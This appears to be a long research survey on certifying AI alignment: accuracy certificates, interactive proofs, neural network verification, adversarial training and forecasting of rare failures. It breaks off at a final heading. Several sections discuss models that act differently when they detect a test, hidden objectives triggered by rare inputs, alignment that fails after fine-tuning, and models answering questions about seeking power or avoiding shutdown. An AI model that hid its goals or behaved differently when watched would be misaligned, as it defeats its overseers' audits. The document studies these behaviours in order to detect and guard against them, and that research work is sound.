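# Guarantees about a model's internal computation as a target for alignment audits

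## What an accuracy certificate proves and why it leaves a model's goals open

An alignment audit investigates whether an AI model has goals or dispositions that its developers did not intend. The auditor might be a team at the company that trained the model, a government institute or a customer. Audits mostly study behaviour, by sending the model many inputs and examining its outputs. Some also study the computation that produces the behaviour. A trained neural network consists of fixed numbers, called weights, and a procedure that combines them with an input. The intermediate numbers this procedure computes are called activations. An auditor with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access can also read its weights and activations. Interpretability is the study of how those numbers produce the model's behaviour.

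Here, a model's goal, or objective, means the outcome that its computation tends to bring about across situations, including untested ones. A model can have a goal in this sense without having wishes or feelings. Goals are hard to audit because a record of past behaviour doesn't establish what the model would do in untested situations. If a cashier has never taken money while the camera was on, the footage can't show whether the cashier is honest or is waiting for the camera to break.

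A certificate is a claim about a model together with evidence that a checker can verify without trusting whoever supplied it. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who has supposedly collected good data, trained a good model on it, and now offers it to a buyer as 80% accurate. The buyer has only the seller's word for this and would like an accuracy certificate, which proves that the model's answers are right at a stated rate on a stated distribution of inputs. A distribution specifies how likely each input is. One example is the mix of questions that a help desk receives in a year. Theorists have worked out several ways to produce accuracy certificates. The guarantees are strong but precisely limited, and they don't cover a model's goals.

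### Interactive proofs

The certificates derive from the interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. An untrusted prover, with as much computing power as it needs, supplies a claim and the evidence for it. A weaker but trusted verifier asks the prover questions, usually chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) give the example of a powerful AI system that writes code in an inscrutable way, and a weaker trusted system that could not have written the code but must decide whether it meets the specification.

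A proof system needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can, with high probability, get the verifier to accept a true claim. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim, except with some small probability. Soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code, as long as the prover doesn't know the verifier's random choices in advance. Shamir showed in 1992 that an efficient verifier can use such a system to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Complexity theorists believe that this covers far more problems than the verifier could solve alone.

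*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a language model that hands a conference organiser a long schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, such as that a certain speaker is not in two rooms at once, and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model replies. Repeating the check helps more when the schedule violates more requirements. With 1,000 requirements, twenty random checks miss every violation about 1.2% of the time if the schedule violates 200 of them, but 98% of the time if it violates only one.

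An average-case claim describes how often something happens when inputs come from a stated distribution, while a worst-case claim holds for every input in a stated set, however rare. In Hammond and Adam-Day's coding example, a verifier with low average loss usually judges unseen code correctly, but a clever prover may still have particular programs that fool it. If the verifier has low worst-case loss, every program has at most a small chance of fooling it.

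### PAC verification

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the definition of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner sees labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not, and picks a rule h from a class H of candidate rules. The loss of the rule, L(h), is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the distribution D. Write L(H) for the lowest loss that the class allows. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked whether a client with little data can check a rule that a company with a lot of data has learned. They call a class α-PAC verifiable, for a number α of at least 1, if there is an efficient prover and an efficient verifier such that for every distribution D and every positive ε and δ:

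- after talking to the honest prover, the verifier outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule h with L(h) ≤ α · L(H) + ε;
- after talking to any prover at all, the verifier, with probability at least 1 − δ, either rejects or outputs a rule that satisfies the same inequality.

Suppose α is 2, ε is one percentage point, δ is 5%, and the best rule in the class errs on 3% of emails. Then the verifier has at most a 5% chance of accepting a rule that errs on more than 7% of emails. That chance comes from the randomness of the verifier's own samples and coin tosses.

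The client needs a prover to help it judge L(H), the lowest loss of any rule in the class. It can estimate the loss of the offered rule from a modest sample, but a rule that errs on 15% of cases might be superb or very poor compared with the rest of its class. The client cannot tell without searching the class, which is the work it wanted to avoid. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this for some classes with a "certificate of loss", evidence that no rule in the class does much better than the one offered.

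A lending example illustrates their simplest case. Each rule in the class approves every applicant whose income is above some cut-off and refuses everyone below it. The company points to two groups, each making up 10% of applicants: people with incomes below £30,000 who would repay, and people with incomes above £30,000 who would default. Any cut-off below £30,000 wrongly approves the whole second group, and any other cut-off wrongly refuses the whole first group. Every cut-off therefore errs on at least 10% of applicants, which the client can confirm by estimating the size of the two groups. If the company's rule errs on 12%, its error rate is at most two percentage points above that of the best possible cut-off.

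For rules built from d such cut-offs, the verifier needs on the order of √d samples (ignoring logarithms), while learning from scratch takes on the order of d. But Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which the verifier needs about as many samples as a learner does. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024) extend the favourable cases to functions of n yes-or-no inputs that depend on only k of them. Their verifier needs on the order of 2^k examples however large n is. They also show that the problem becomes trivial if the honest prover need not be efficient, because a constant number of labelled examples is then enough for any class of yes-or-no functions. All the classes in these results are much simpler than what a large language model computes.

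*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) distinguishes distribution-free verification, where the protocol has to work for any distribution D, from distribution-specific verification, where the distribution of inputs (though not of their labels) is fixed beforehand. Even in the distribution-free case, the verdict is about average error on the particular D that supplied the samples, so the term "distribution-free" does not imply a worst-case guarantee over inputs.

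Goldwasser and colleagues also explain why a proof of honest training could not replace PAC verification. Cryptographers can prove that a company ran a computation exactly as promised, but such a proof would not reveal skewed training data, and a model can turn out badly even when both the data and the execution were flawless. PAC verification therefore certifies the trained model's accuracy, regardless of how it was trained. That suits a buyer of spam filters, but an auditor of goals needs to know which computation produces the low error, since computations that serve different goals can be equally accurate.

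### Models that prove each answer

High average accuracy also doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Bob, who is studying for an algebra exam and asks a language model that scores 90% on algebra benchmarks a question. The model tells him the answer is 42, but he can't tell from its score whether that is right. The paper proposes self-proving models, which output an answer and then prove it correct to a fixed verification algorithm V that humans have written for the task.

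Let F*(x) be the correct answer to input x. The algorithm V must be complete, meaning that some honest prover gets it to accept F*(x) on every input x. It must also be sound, meaning that on any input, no prover can get V to accept a wrong answer with probability greater than s. Both are worst-case claims about V. The model's verifiability is an average-case measure, the probability that V accepts when x is drawn from a distribution μ and the model supplies both the answer and the proof. If verifiability is β, the model answers correctly with probability at least β − s on inputs from μ. Whenever the model answers wrongly, on any input, V rejects with probability at least 1 − s.

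Amit and colleagues tried this on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and its proof is the pair of numbers 3 and −1, because 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, which equals 6, so no common divisor is larger. A wrong answer therefore never has a valid proof, and s is zero. Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, with 6.3 million weights, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested each on 1,000 new pairs. An ordinary model got 99.8% right and proved none of its answers. A model trained on records of accepted proofs got 98.8% right and proved 60.3%, and further training that rewarded it when the verifier accepted its proof raised the proved share to 78.3%. Showing the model intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm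 during training gave the highest proved share, 96.0%, with 98.6% of answers right.

This guarantee is about as strong as one can be within its range, but the range is narrow. If Bob acts only on answers that V accepts, he will not act on a wrong divisor, whatever defects or hidden purposes the model has, so for that one use he need not care what its goals are. But these methods need a separate trained model and verifier for each task, and a verifier exists only where someone can state what a correct answer is. Nobody has written a V for "this model has no unintended goal". Many tasks also have more than one correct output. Amit and colleagues extend their definition to cover these tasks, and V then accepts any correct output. Thousands of different programs may satisfy the same specification, and proving that the model's program is one of them does not limit which one the model produces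 or what else that program does.

### Certifying a measured rate

In September 2026 a third kind of certificate appeared, closer to what auditors do now. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a protocol for checking a rate that a model's owner publishes. The rate is the share of inputs from some distribution on which the model's output satisfies a yes-or-no rule, such as "the answer is wrong" or "a human judge finds the reply harmful". The auditor should accept a rate that is off by at most a small tolerance and reject one that is off by more than a larger tolerance. If the two tolerances differ by g, the owner evaluates about 1/g² outputs and the auditor re-evaluates about 1/g of them. With g at one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 evaluations for the owner and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors, which is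 a substantial saving for the auditor when each evaluation needs a paid expert.

The saving applies to evaluations but not always to data. An auditor who draws inputs from a real population still needs about 1/g² of them, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol avoids this unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. If a public program generates the inputs instead, the auditor needs only about 1/g. A lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model can then choose the test set, so the owner does the work once and any number of auditors can check it. However, this certificate covers only generated inputs. If real inputs differ from generated ones by τ in total variation (the largest possible difference in the probability of any event), the certified rate can be off by a further τ, which the protocol does not measure. The framework also tolerates disagreement between the owner's judges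 and the auditor's, as long as it averages less than g/2.

Couteau and colleagues show that many familiar measurements reduce to such rates, among them accuracy, several definitions of group fairness, calibration, the rate of harmful replies, and robustness to small changes in the input. The certified harmlessness rate is the closest of these to an alignment property, but it is still a frequency. The authors state that their robustness certificate covers an average over perturbations and is not a guarantee for each one. They also limit every certificate to the exact generator, model and scoring rule of the audit, so any change to the model requires a new certificate.

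### Rare and untested inputs

Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one query in a billion. The chance that a million independent tests reveal a failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.1%. If people then use the model ten billion times, they should expect ten failures. This can happen even if the tests are good and the developer is honest.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean record can establish. If the true failure rate is p, then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) and falls to 5% when np is about 3. So an auditor who sees no failures in n tests can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean tests, the rate could still be three in a million, or 30,000 failures in ten billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion clean tests.

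A prover can reduce the work this check takes, but it remains the same kind of check. In the protocol of Couteau and colleagues, the auditor would need on the order of a billion evaluations for a g of one in a billion. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), a verifier uses two competing provers, at least one of them honest, to choose the more accurate of two models. Without provers, the natural method takes about 1/η² samples to get within an error of η. With the two provers, the verifier sometimes needs only a single query to the ground truth. But *Refereed Learning* proves that the verifier still needs at least 1/η samples from the ground truth if it can access that truth only through labelled samples, or if it knows nothing about the input distribution beyond its samples.

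Accuracy figures can understate the problem for goals, because the inputs on which a model fails may not be randomly distributed. An unintended objective could have no effect on ordinary requests and affect the model's behavior only when, for example, the model controls a large payment. Such situations can be as rare as one in a billion and still be the ones that matter. A worst-case guarantee would cover them, if anyone could establish one for a large model.

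The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are a fair draw from the conditions of use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines what happens when a model can pick up cues that it is in a test. His setting contains a space of hypotheses about the model. Each hypothesis θ fixes how the model would act after any history of interaction h and given any cue z that is correlated with testing. The theorem has these assumptions:

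- the evaluator observes behaviour on only a finite set of histories;
- some hypotheses in the space let behaviour depend on z;
- two different hypotheses agree on every history in the tested set and disagree on histories outside it.

The two hypotheses therefore produce identical distributions of test results, so no behavioural test over that set of histories can show which is true.

The third assumption contains nearly the whole conclusion, and the proof takes only a few lines. Any dispute should be about whether such pairs of hypotheses exist for real models. Santos-Grueiro argues that any finite set of observations leaves the behaviour of a very large network underdetermined, unless something else, such as inductive biases (the tendencies of training to favour some solutions over others), fixes what the network does outside those observations. Running more tests of the same kind may not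 resolve this, because the new data carry the same cues, represented by z. He cites studies in which models did behave differently when the context resembled an assessment.

### Same outputs, different insides

If an auditor knew a model's output on every possible input, the first gap would close, but a second would remain because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by a and then by b multiplies it by 12 overall whether a = 3 and b = 4 or a = 2 and b = 6. Adding 1 to a makes the first version multiply by 16 and the second by 18. Training also changes weights, so two models that now give the same output on every input can behave differently after identical further training.

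This hidden difference affects nobody while the weights stay fixed, but in practice they seldom stay fixed for long. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that developers fine-tune language models for particular tasks, update them periodically, and sometimes adapt them while they are in use. The paper defines two kinds of alignment. Let O be a set of forbidden input-output pairs, and let V be a set of training data. A model is statically aligned with respect to O if it never responds to an input with an output forbidden for that input. It is robustly aligned if this also holds after one step of gradient descent on V, whatever the step size. Gradient descent is the standard procedure that moves every weight in the direction that reduces error on the data.

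The theorem holds for every non-empty O and every non-empty V, under non-degeneracy conditions that Bakman and colleagues call mild. Static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and no black-box evaluation can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries. The update data can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden behaviour. A companion theorem shows that the number of forbidden outputs that appear after the update can be arbitrarily large, and can grow in proportion to the number of spare parameters in the network. Bakman and colleagues also produced language models that passed standard black-box tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, then failed after a single update on harmless data.

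The theorem shows that such models can exist, and the example models were deliberately trained to behave this way, so neither result shows how often ordinary training produces one. The definition is also strict, since it requires stability at every step size, including sizes no engineer would use. The theorem applies only to black-box access. An auditor who has the weights can copy the model, carry out a planned update and test the result. This tests only one update at a time, so it helps a company about to fine-tune on a known dataset but does little for one that releases its weights to the public.

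The result bears on goals only indirectly, because a set of forbidden outputs is not an objective, and a model could fail the robustness definition without having anything worth calling a goal. But a developer who audits a model usually also wants to know how its successors will behave, and the model's outputs do not guarantee this even if the auditor knows all of them. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this problem, because an explanation is another output and, as Zhang and colleagues note, may not describe how the model reached its answer.

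### What behaviour can still show

One could reasonably reply that a model's behavior across enough varied situations is good evidence of its goals, even though an impossibility theorem rules out certainty. People judge each other's aims this way. A model that has behaved well as a tutor, a programmer and a negotiator, under pressure and with money at stake, has been in many situations where a bad objective could have affected its behavior.

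Santos-Grueiro agrees with much of this. He presents his theorem as conditional, and writes that behavioural tests can find concrete failures and bound behaviour in the conditions they cover. He also notes that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's objective from its actions, can identify objectives under classical assumptions, including that the agent acts the same way whether or not someone is collecting data on it.

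Suppose an auditor is 90% confident that a model has the intended goal. She gives 9% to a bad goal that testing would reveal and 1% to a bad goal that would produce flawless test results. If the model passes every test, she can rule out the 9% and should now put about 98.9% on the intended goal and 1.1% on the hidden bad one. Testing has cut the total probability of a bad goal from 10% to 1.1%, which is a large gain. But the odds between the intended goal and the hidden one remain 90 to 1, and more tests of the same kind will not change them. The disagreement is therefore about the initial 1%. Those who trust behaviour think it should be tiny, because one stable disposition is a simpler product of training than a disposition with an exception built in. The theorem gives no reason to raise or lower that probability. Evidence about how training shapes models would bear on it, and so would evidence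 from inside the model.

Better tests can also help by removing the cues. Santos-Grueiro bounds how far a model's behaviour in use can differ from its behaviour in testing. If I is the information that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in, then the total variation distance between its actions in the two settings is at most √(2I). With I at 0.005 nats (a coin toss carries about 0.69), no action can be more than ten percentage points more likely in use than in testing. This is a useful limit on common misbehaviour but almost no limit on rare misbehaviour. To rule out a difference of one in a billion, I would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ nats, and no realistic test environment will match real use that closely.

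### Four questions for any replacement

Researchers have proposed several guarantees that use a model's weights and activations to cover what accuracy certificates leave out. Accuracy certificates set the standard for these proposals because they already provide much of what one wants from a certificate. Four questions help compare a proposed replacement with them.

An accuracy certificate makes an exact claim, but that claim has almost no bearing on the model's goals. A guarantee that replaces it can easily have the opposite problem. For example, "the model is not deceptive" bears directly on goals, but it can't be checked until someone defines it in terms of weights, activations or behaviour. A guarantee about internal computation needs both a precise claim and an argument that connects the claim to what the model will tend to bring about.

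A checker can verify an accuracy certificate without trusting the prover. It has to trust its own samples, random choices and scoring of outputs, and it needs some assurance that the company will serve the same model it submitted for the audit. Claims about a model's internals tend to require more trust, for example in white-box access that the developer controls, or in an interpretation of some activations that only the developer's staff have examined.

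PAC verification is interesting only where checking takes fewer resources than learning, and Couteau and colleagues count every evaluation that the auditor has to make. Checking a claim about internals might take computing time that grows with the size of the network, or months of work by people who understand it. If only the developer has the resources to check a guarantee, outsiders still have to take the developer's word for it.

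A guarantee about a model should hold even if someone, or some training process, has arranged the model's internals to look harmless. Accuracy certificates trivially meet this requirement because they don't cover internals. A guarantee based on reading the weights is vulnerable to such an arrangement, because many different weights can produce the same outputs, and some may look more harmless than others. Just as soundness in an interactive proof means that no prover can succeed with a false claim, soundness here means that no arrangement of the weights can make a bad model pass.

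## Proving that no input leads to a forbidden output

The strongest claim about a model's behaviour is that no input in a set X produces an output in a forbidden set F. If X contains every input the model could receive, a proof of this claim covers one-in-a-billion inputs as well as common ones. It also rules out a model that avoids F only in tests, because X includes the inputs the model receives in deployment.

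One argument for pursuing such proofs is that if no input can lead a model to act catastrophically, its users are safe from catastrophe whatever its objective is. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, similarly aim for a model that never fails catastrophically in use. Their definition of high-stakes reliability needs a measure of ordinary performance and a notion of catastrophic failure, but doesn't mention goals.

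However, the argument applies only to the outputs in F. A model with an unintended objective could still pursue it through permitted outputs, for example by giving millions of people slightly slanted financial advice. The model's goals become irrelevant to the risk of catastrophe only if F contains every output that could contribute to a catastrophe.

### Specifying a catastrophe

A proof about F requires a mathematical definition of F, which can be hard to write. Bollig (2026) gives an example in *Verification of Neural Networks*. Proving that an image classifier recognises dogs would require a formal definition of which images show a dog, and anyone who had that definition would probably not need the classifier. Researchers therefore prove properties they can define mathematically, such as that a small change to an image does not change its label.

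Harm is even harder to define, because it often depends on circumstances. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) defines harm as a function H(y) of the output y alone. Under this definition, a command that deletes every record in a database is either always harmful or never harmful. But the same command may be correct on a test copy and disastrous on a hospital's live system. Making harm a function H(x, y) of both the input x and the output helps if the input correctly states which system the model is working on.

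Sometimes even the input and output together are not enough to determine whether an output is harmful. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction. This may be harmless given current knowledge, but dangerous if a pathogen later emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. The input and output are the same in both cases, so no function of them can distinguish the two cases.

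Yao goes further and concludes that perfectly safe machine learning is logically impossible. He argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, and that teaching a model to be safe would take examples they could generate only from a complete list. This doesn't follow, because people can often recognise a violation that they could not have listed in advance, and a model can learn from examples they label. But recognising violations doesn't supply a definition of F. A developer could train a classifier on the labels and define F as whatever the classifier flags, but then the proof wouldn't rule out violations that the classifier misses.

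Developers could also forbid more than necessary. Großmann accepts that they can specify narrow targets, such as a list of approved actions. A rule against every deletion command would protect the hospital, but it would stop the model from cleaning up the test copy. The approved actions would also have to be harmless in every combination, which is hard to establish for an agent that writes code or sends messages.

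### Bound propagation

Once someone has defined F, programs called verifiers try to prove the claim from the network's weights. They use a method called bound propagation, which pushes whole ranges of inputs through the network, because even one real-valued input has infinitely many possible values and can't be tested one value at a time.

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The simplest method for bounding y tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never both positive. The method misses this because it doesn't track how the terms vary together.

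A bound of 2 is too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1.5, but the verifier can split the range at x = 0. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and y = x. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is zero and y = −x. In both halves y is at most 1, so the verifier has found the exact maximum and proved the claim.

Better bounds can make some splits unnecessary. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both terms gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1 without any split, because the x's cancel. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, and the verifier usually has to split anyway. Every neuron whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. Branch and bound reduces the work by splitting only the regions where the current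 bound is too loose.

If any of these bounds is loose, it can stop a verifier from proving a true claim, but it can't lead to a proof of a false one. This matters if a developer has an interest in passing the audit. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that need splitting. A developer could use such a tool to make a network harder to verify, but not to make a sound verifier prove a false claim.

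### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, which had eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and thirteen tools and 30 sets in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

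The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the claims about the largest one were very local.

| Problem set | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state of a controlled system, within fixed bounds |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same classification |
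| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions obeys set rules over ranges of five inputs |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | An image keeps its label if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | An image keeps its label under small changes to between one and all of its 150,528 pixel values |

The ViT networks are transformers, like large language models. Their designers gave them only two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. The networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

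The safeNLP problems are closer to questions an alignment auditor might ask. One involves detecting when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model first turns the user's question into numbers, and a small classifier takes 30 of those numbers as input. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model. It is also limited to inputs inside a box around paraphrases that the benchmark's designers generated, and other ways of asking the question may fall outside that box.

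Training a network to be easy to verify reduces the difficulty but does not remove it. One classifier of small photographs, trained this way, labelled 83.5% of them correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if each pixel value changed by at most 2/255. Another 6.6% of the verification problems were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. For changes of up to 8/255, a classifier of the same design labelled 57.2% of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label would stay the same for 35.5%.

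Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model, so they check single layers instead. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does cover all of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It tries to show that the predicted next token (a word or part of one) stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change by up to 0.002, which is usually far less than the change from swapping one word for another. The method certified 54% of cases when it multiplied its error estimates by a safety factor of 1.5, but some of those certificates were wrong. Raising the factor to 2.0 reduced the share to 40%. Tests found no wrong certificates at 2.0, but because the factor was chosen by testing, the certificates are not proofs.

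Verifiers can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools in the 2026 competition that gave incorrect results or omitted a required counterexample. One early-stage tool did so 955 times and α,β-CROWN did so once. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the computer that runs the network rounds its results.

An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is harder, and requires a record of the splits and bounds that a simpler program can recheck. Ladner and colleagues name such records as a long-term goal for the competition. Until verifiers supply them, anyone who accepts such a claim has to trust the verifier or run another one, which requires access to the weights.

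### Undecidability and cost

Some researchers argue that verifying alignment is impossible in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies partly on Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

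No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program is safe. For any harmless program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then does something forbidden. The new program is safe exactly when P never finishes. An algorithm that could determine the safety of every program could therefore also determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

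This argument does not apply to one pass through a fixed network, because the pass always finishes after a known number of operations. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that for networks built from pieces like ReLUs, the usual verification questions are statements about adding and comparing real numbers, all of which an algorithm can decide, though it may take very long. Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works on all programs, and programmers do prove particular programs correct, often by writing them with the proof in mind.

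Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, locate the point where undecidability enters. They study ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer, and ask whether any input in one region leads to an output in another:

- For a single pass, the problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly.
- If the output goes back in as the next input, up to a stated number of times, the problem becomes NEXP-complete, which is much harder. A limit that takes only 100 digits to write can allow nearly 10¹⁰⁰ passes.
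- With no limit on the number of passes, the problem is undecidable.

The undecidability proof also needs unlimited precision, since it stores a computer's whole memory in the digits of single numbers. Real hardware has limited precision. If each of the four values takes up 32 bits, the network has only 2¹²⁸ possible states and must eventually repeat one. A finite check could then settle the question, though it could take longer than the age of the universe.

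A language model feeds its own outputs back in as it writes, and an agent may do so for days while it saves and rereads files. One way to cover these repeated passes is to prove that no permitted input to any single pass leads to a forbidden output. No sequence of passes can then produce one, as long as the permitted inputs include everything that earlier passes could have written. But such a proof would not rule out harm that comes from a series of individually permitted outputs.

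The obstacle for actual language models is the amount of computation a proof requires. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, and that a black-box verifier may in the worst case have to try them all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. A verifier with white-box access can cover many prompts with one bound, but the bound gets looser as the region of inputs it covers gets larger.

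Theoretical results also suggest that transformers are hard to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that deciding whether two simplified transformers are equivalent can require memory that grows exponentially with their size. The paper also cites a proof that verification is undecidable for the kind of attention real language models use, but only if precision is unbounded.

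Hardness results like these concern the worst case. Großmann, who uses them to argue against general guarantees, notes that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the competition's main problems, although the general problem is NP-complete. But people who design benchmarks tend to choose problems that tools have a realistic chance of solving. A model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger than the transformers in the ViT set, and nobody has shown that current methods work at that size.

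Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a fixed, finite system is decidable in principle, though checking it may be intractable. He still objects that an advanced AI may modify itself, and that no algorithm can predict for every such system whether the next modification will preserve safety. That is correct, but a developer could require a new proof before each modification takes effect, though this would also block some safe modifications that come without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, so the remaining dispute is largely about how much a developer should give up for a proof.

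### Searching for failures

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tried to approach worst-case reliability without proofs. They used adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. The task was to continue a story by one sentence without injuring any character. A language model wrote the continuations, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to contain an injury. They treated any injury the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

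The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier accepted. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful ones. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

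After this training, the contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13 minutes for the original classifier. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The final classifier was strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless continuations, yet human raters liked the filtered output about as much as the unfiltered output.

The original classifier and the final one each missed two of 2,447 injurious passages from the usual distribution, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the improvement. The difference appeared only when people searched for failures, which took twice as long with the final classifier. They still found failures, though, and the longer search time doesn't bound how many remain.

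Instead of a proof, adversarial training relies on the assumptions that attackers will find the kinds of input that cause catastrophes in use and that someone can recognise a catastrophic output. Recognising injuries in short stories was fairly easy. Finding the inputs would be much harder if a model misbehaved only when it was given a particular password or controlled a real payment system, because attackers might never produce those conditions.

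### Forecasting rare failures from samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in testing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer once. They therefore use each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. Measuring this probability gives much more information than checking whether one answer was harmful.

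The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending this line predicts the scores of rarer queries.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no harmful answer could still predict that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce one about once in 60 attempts.

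Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were within that range. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

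In another experiment, which came closer to testing a model's goals, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A developer most needs a forecast when no prompt in the test has raised that probability above one half, and in those cases the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18. They caution that these answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

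Forecasting assumes that the scores of rarer queries continue the trend of the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, partly supports this, because the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes one of these. It also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in this distribution or attackers who adapt to the model, and they forecast for at most a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

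A hidden objective could easily break the trend. Suppose a phrase appears in one query in a million and raises the chance of a harmful action from almost zero to almost one. The ten highest scores among 1,000 test queries would almost certainly all come from queries without the phrase, so a line fitted to those scores would not reflect its effect. The weights contain information about that effect, which is one reason to try to estimate rare failures from the weights instead of from samples.

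## Estimating rare failures from the weights with heuristic arguments

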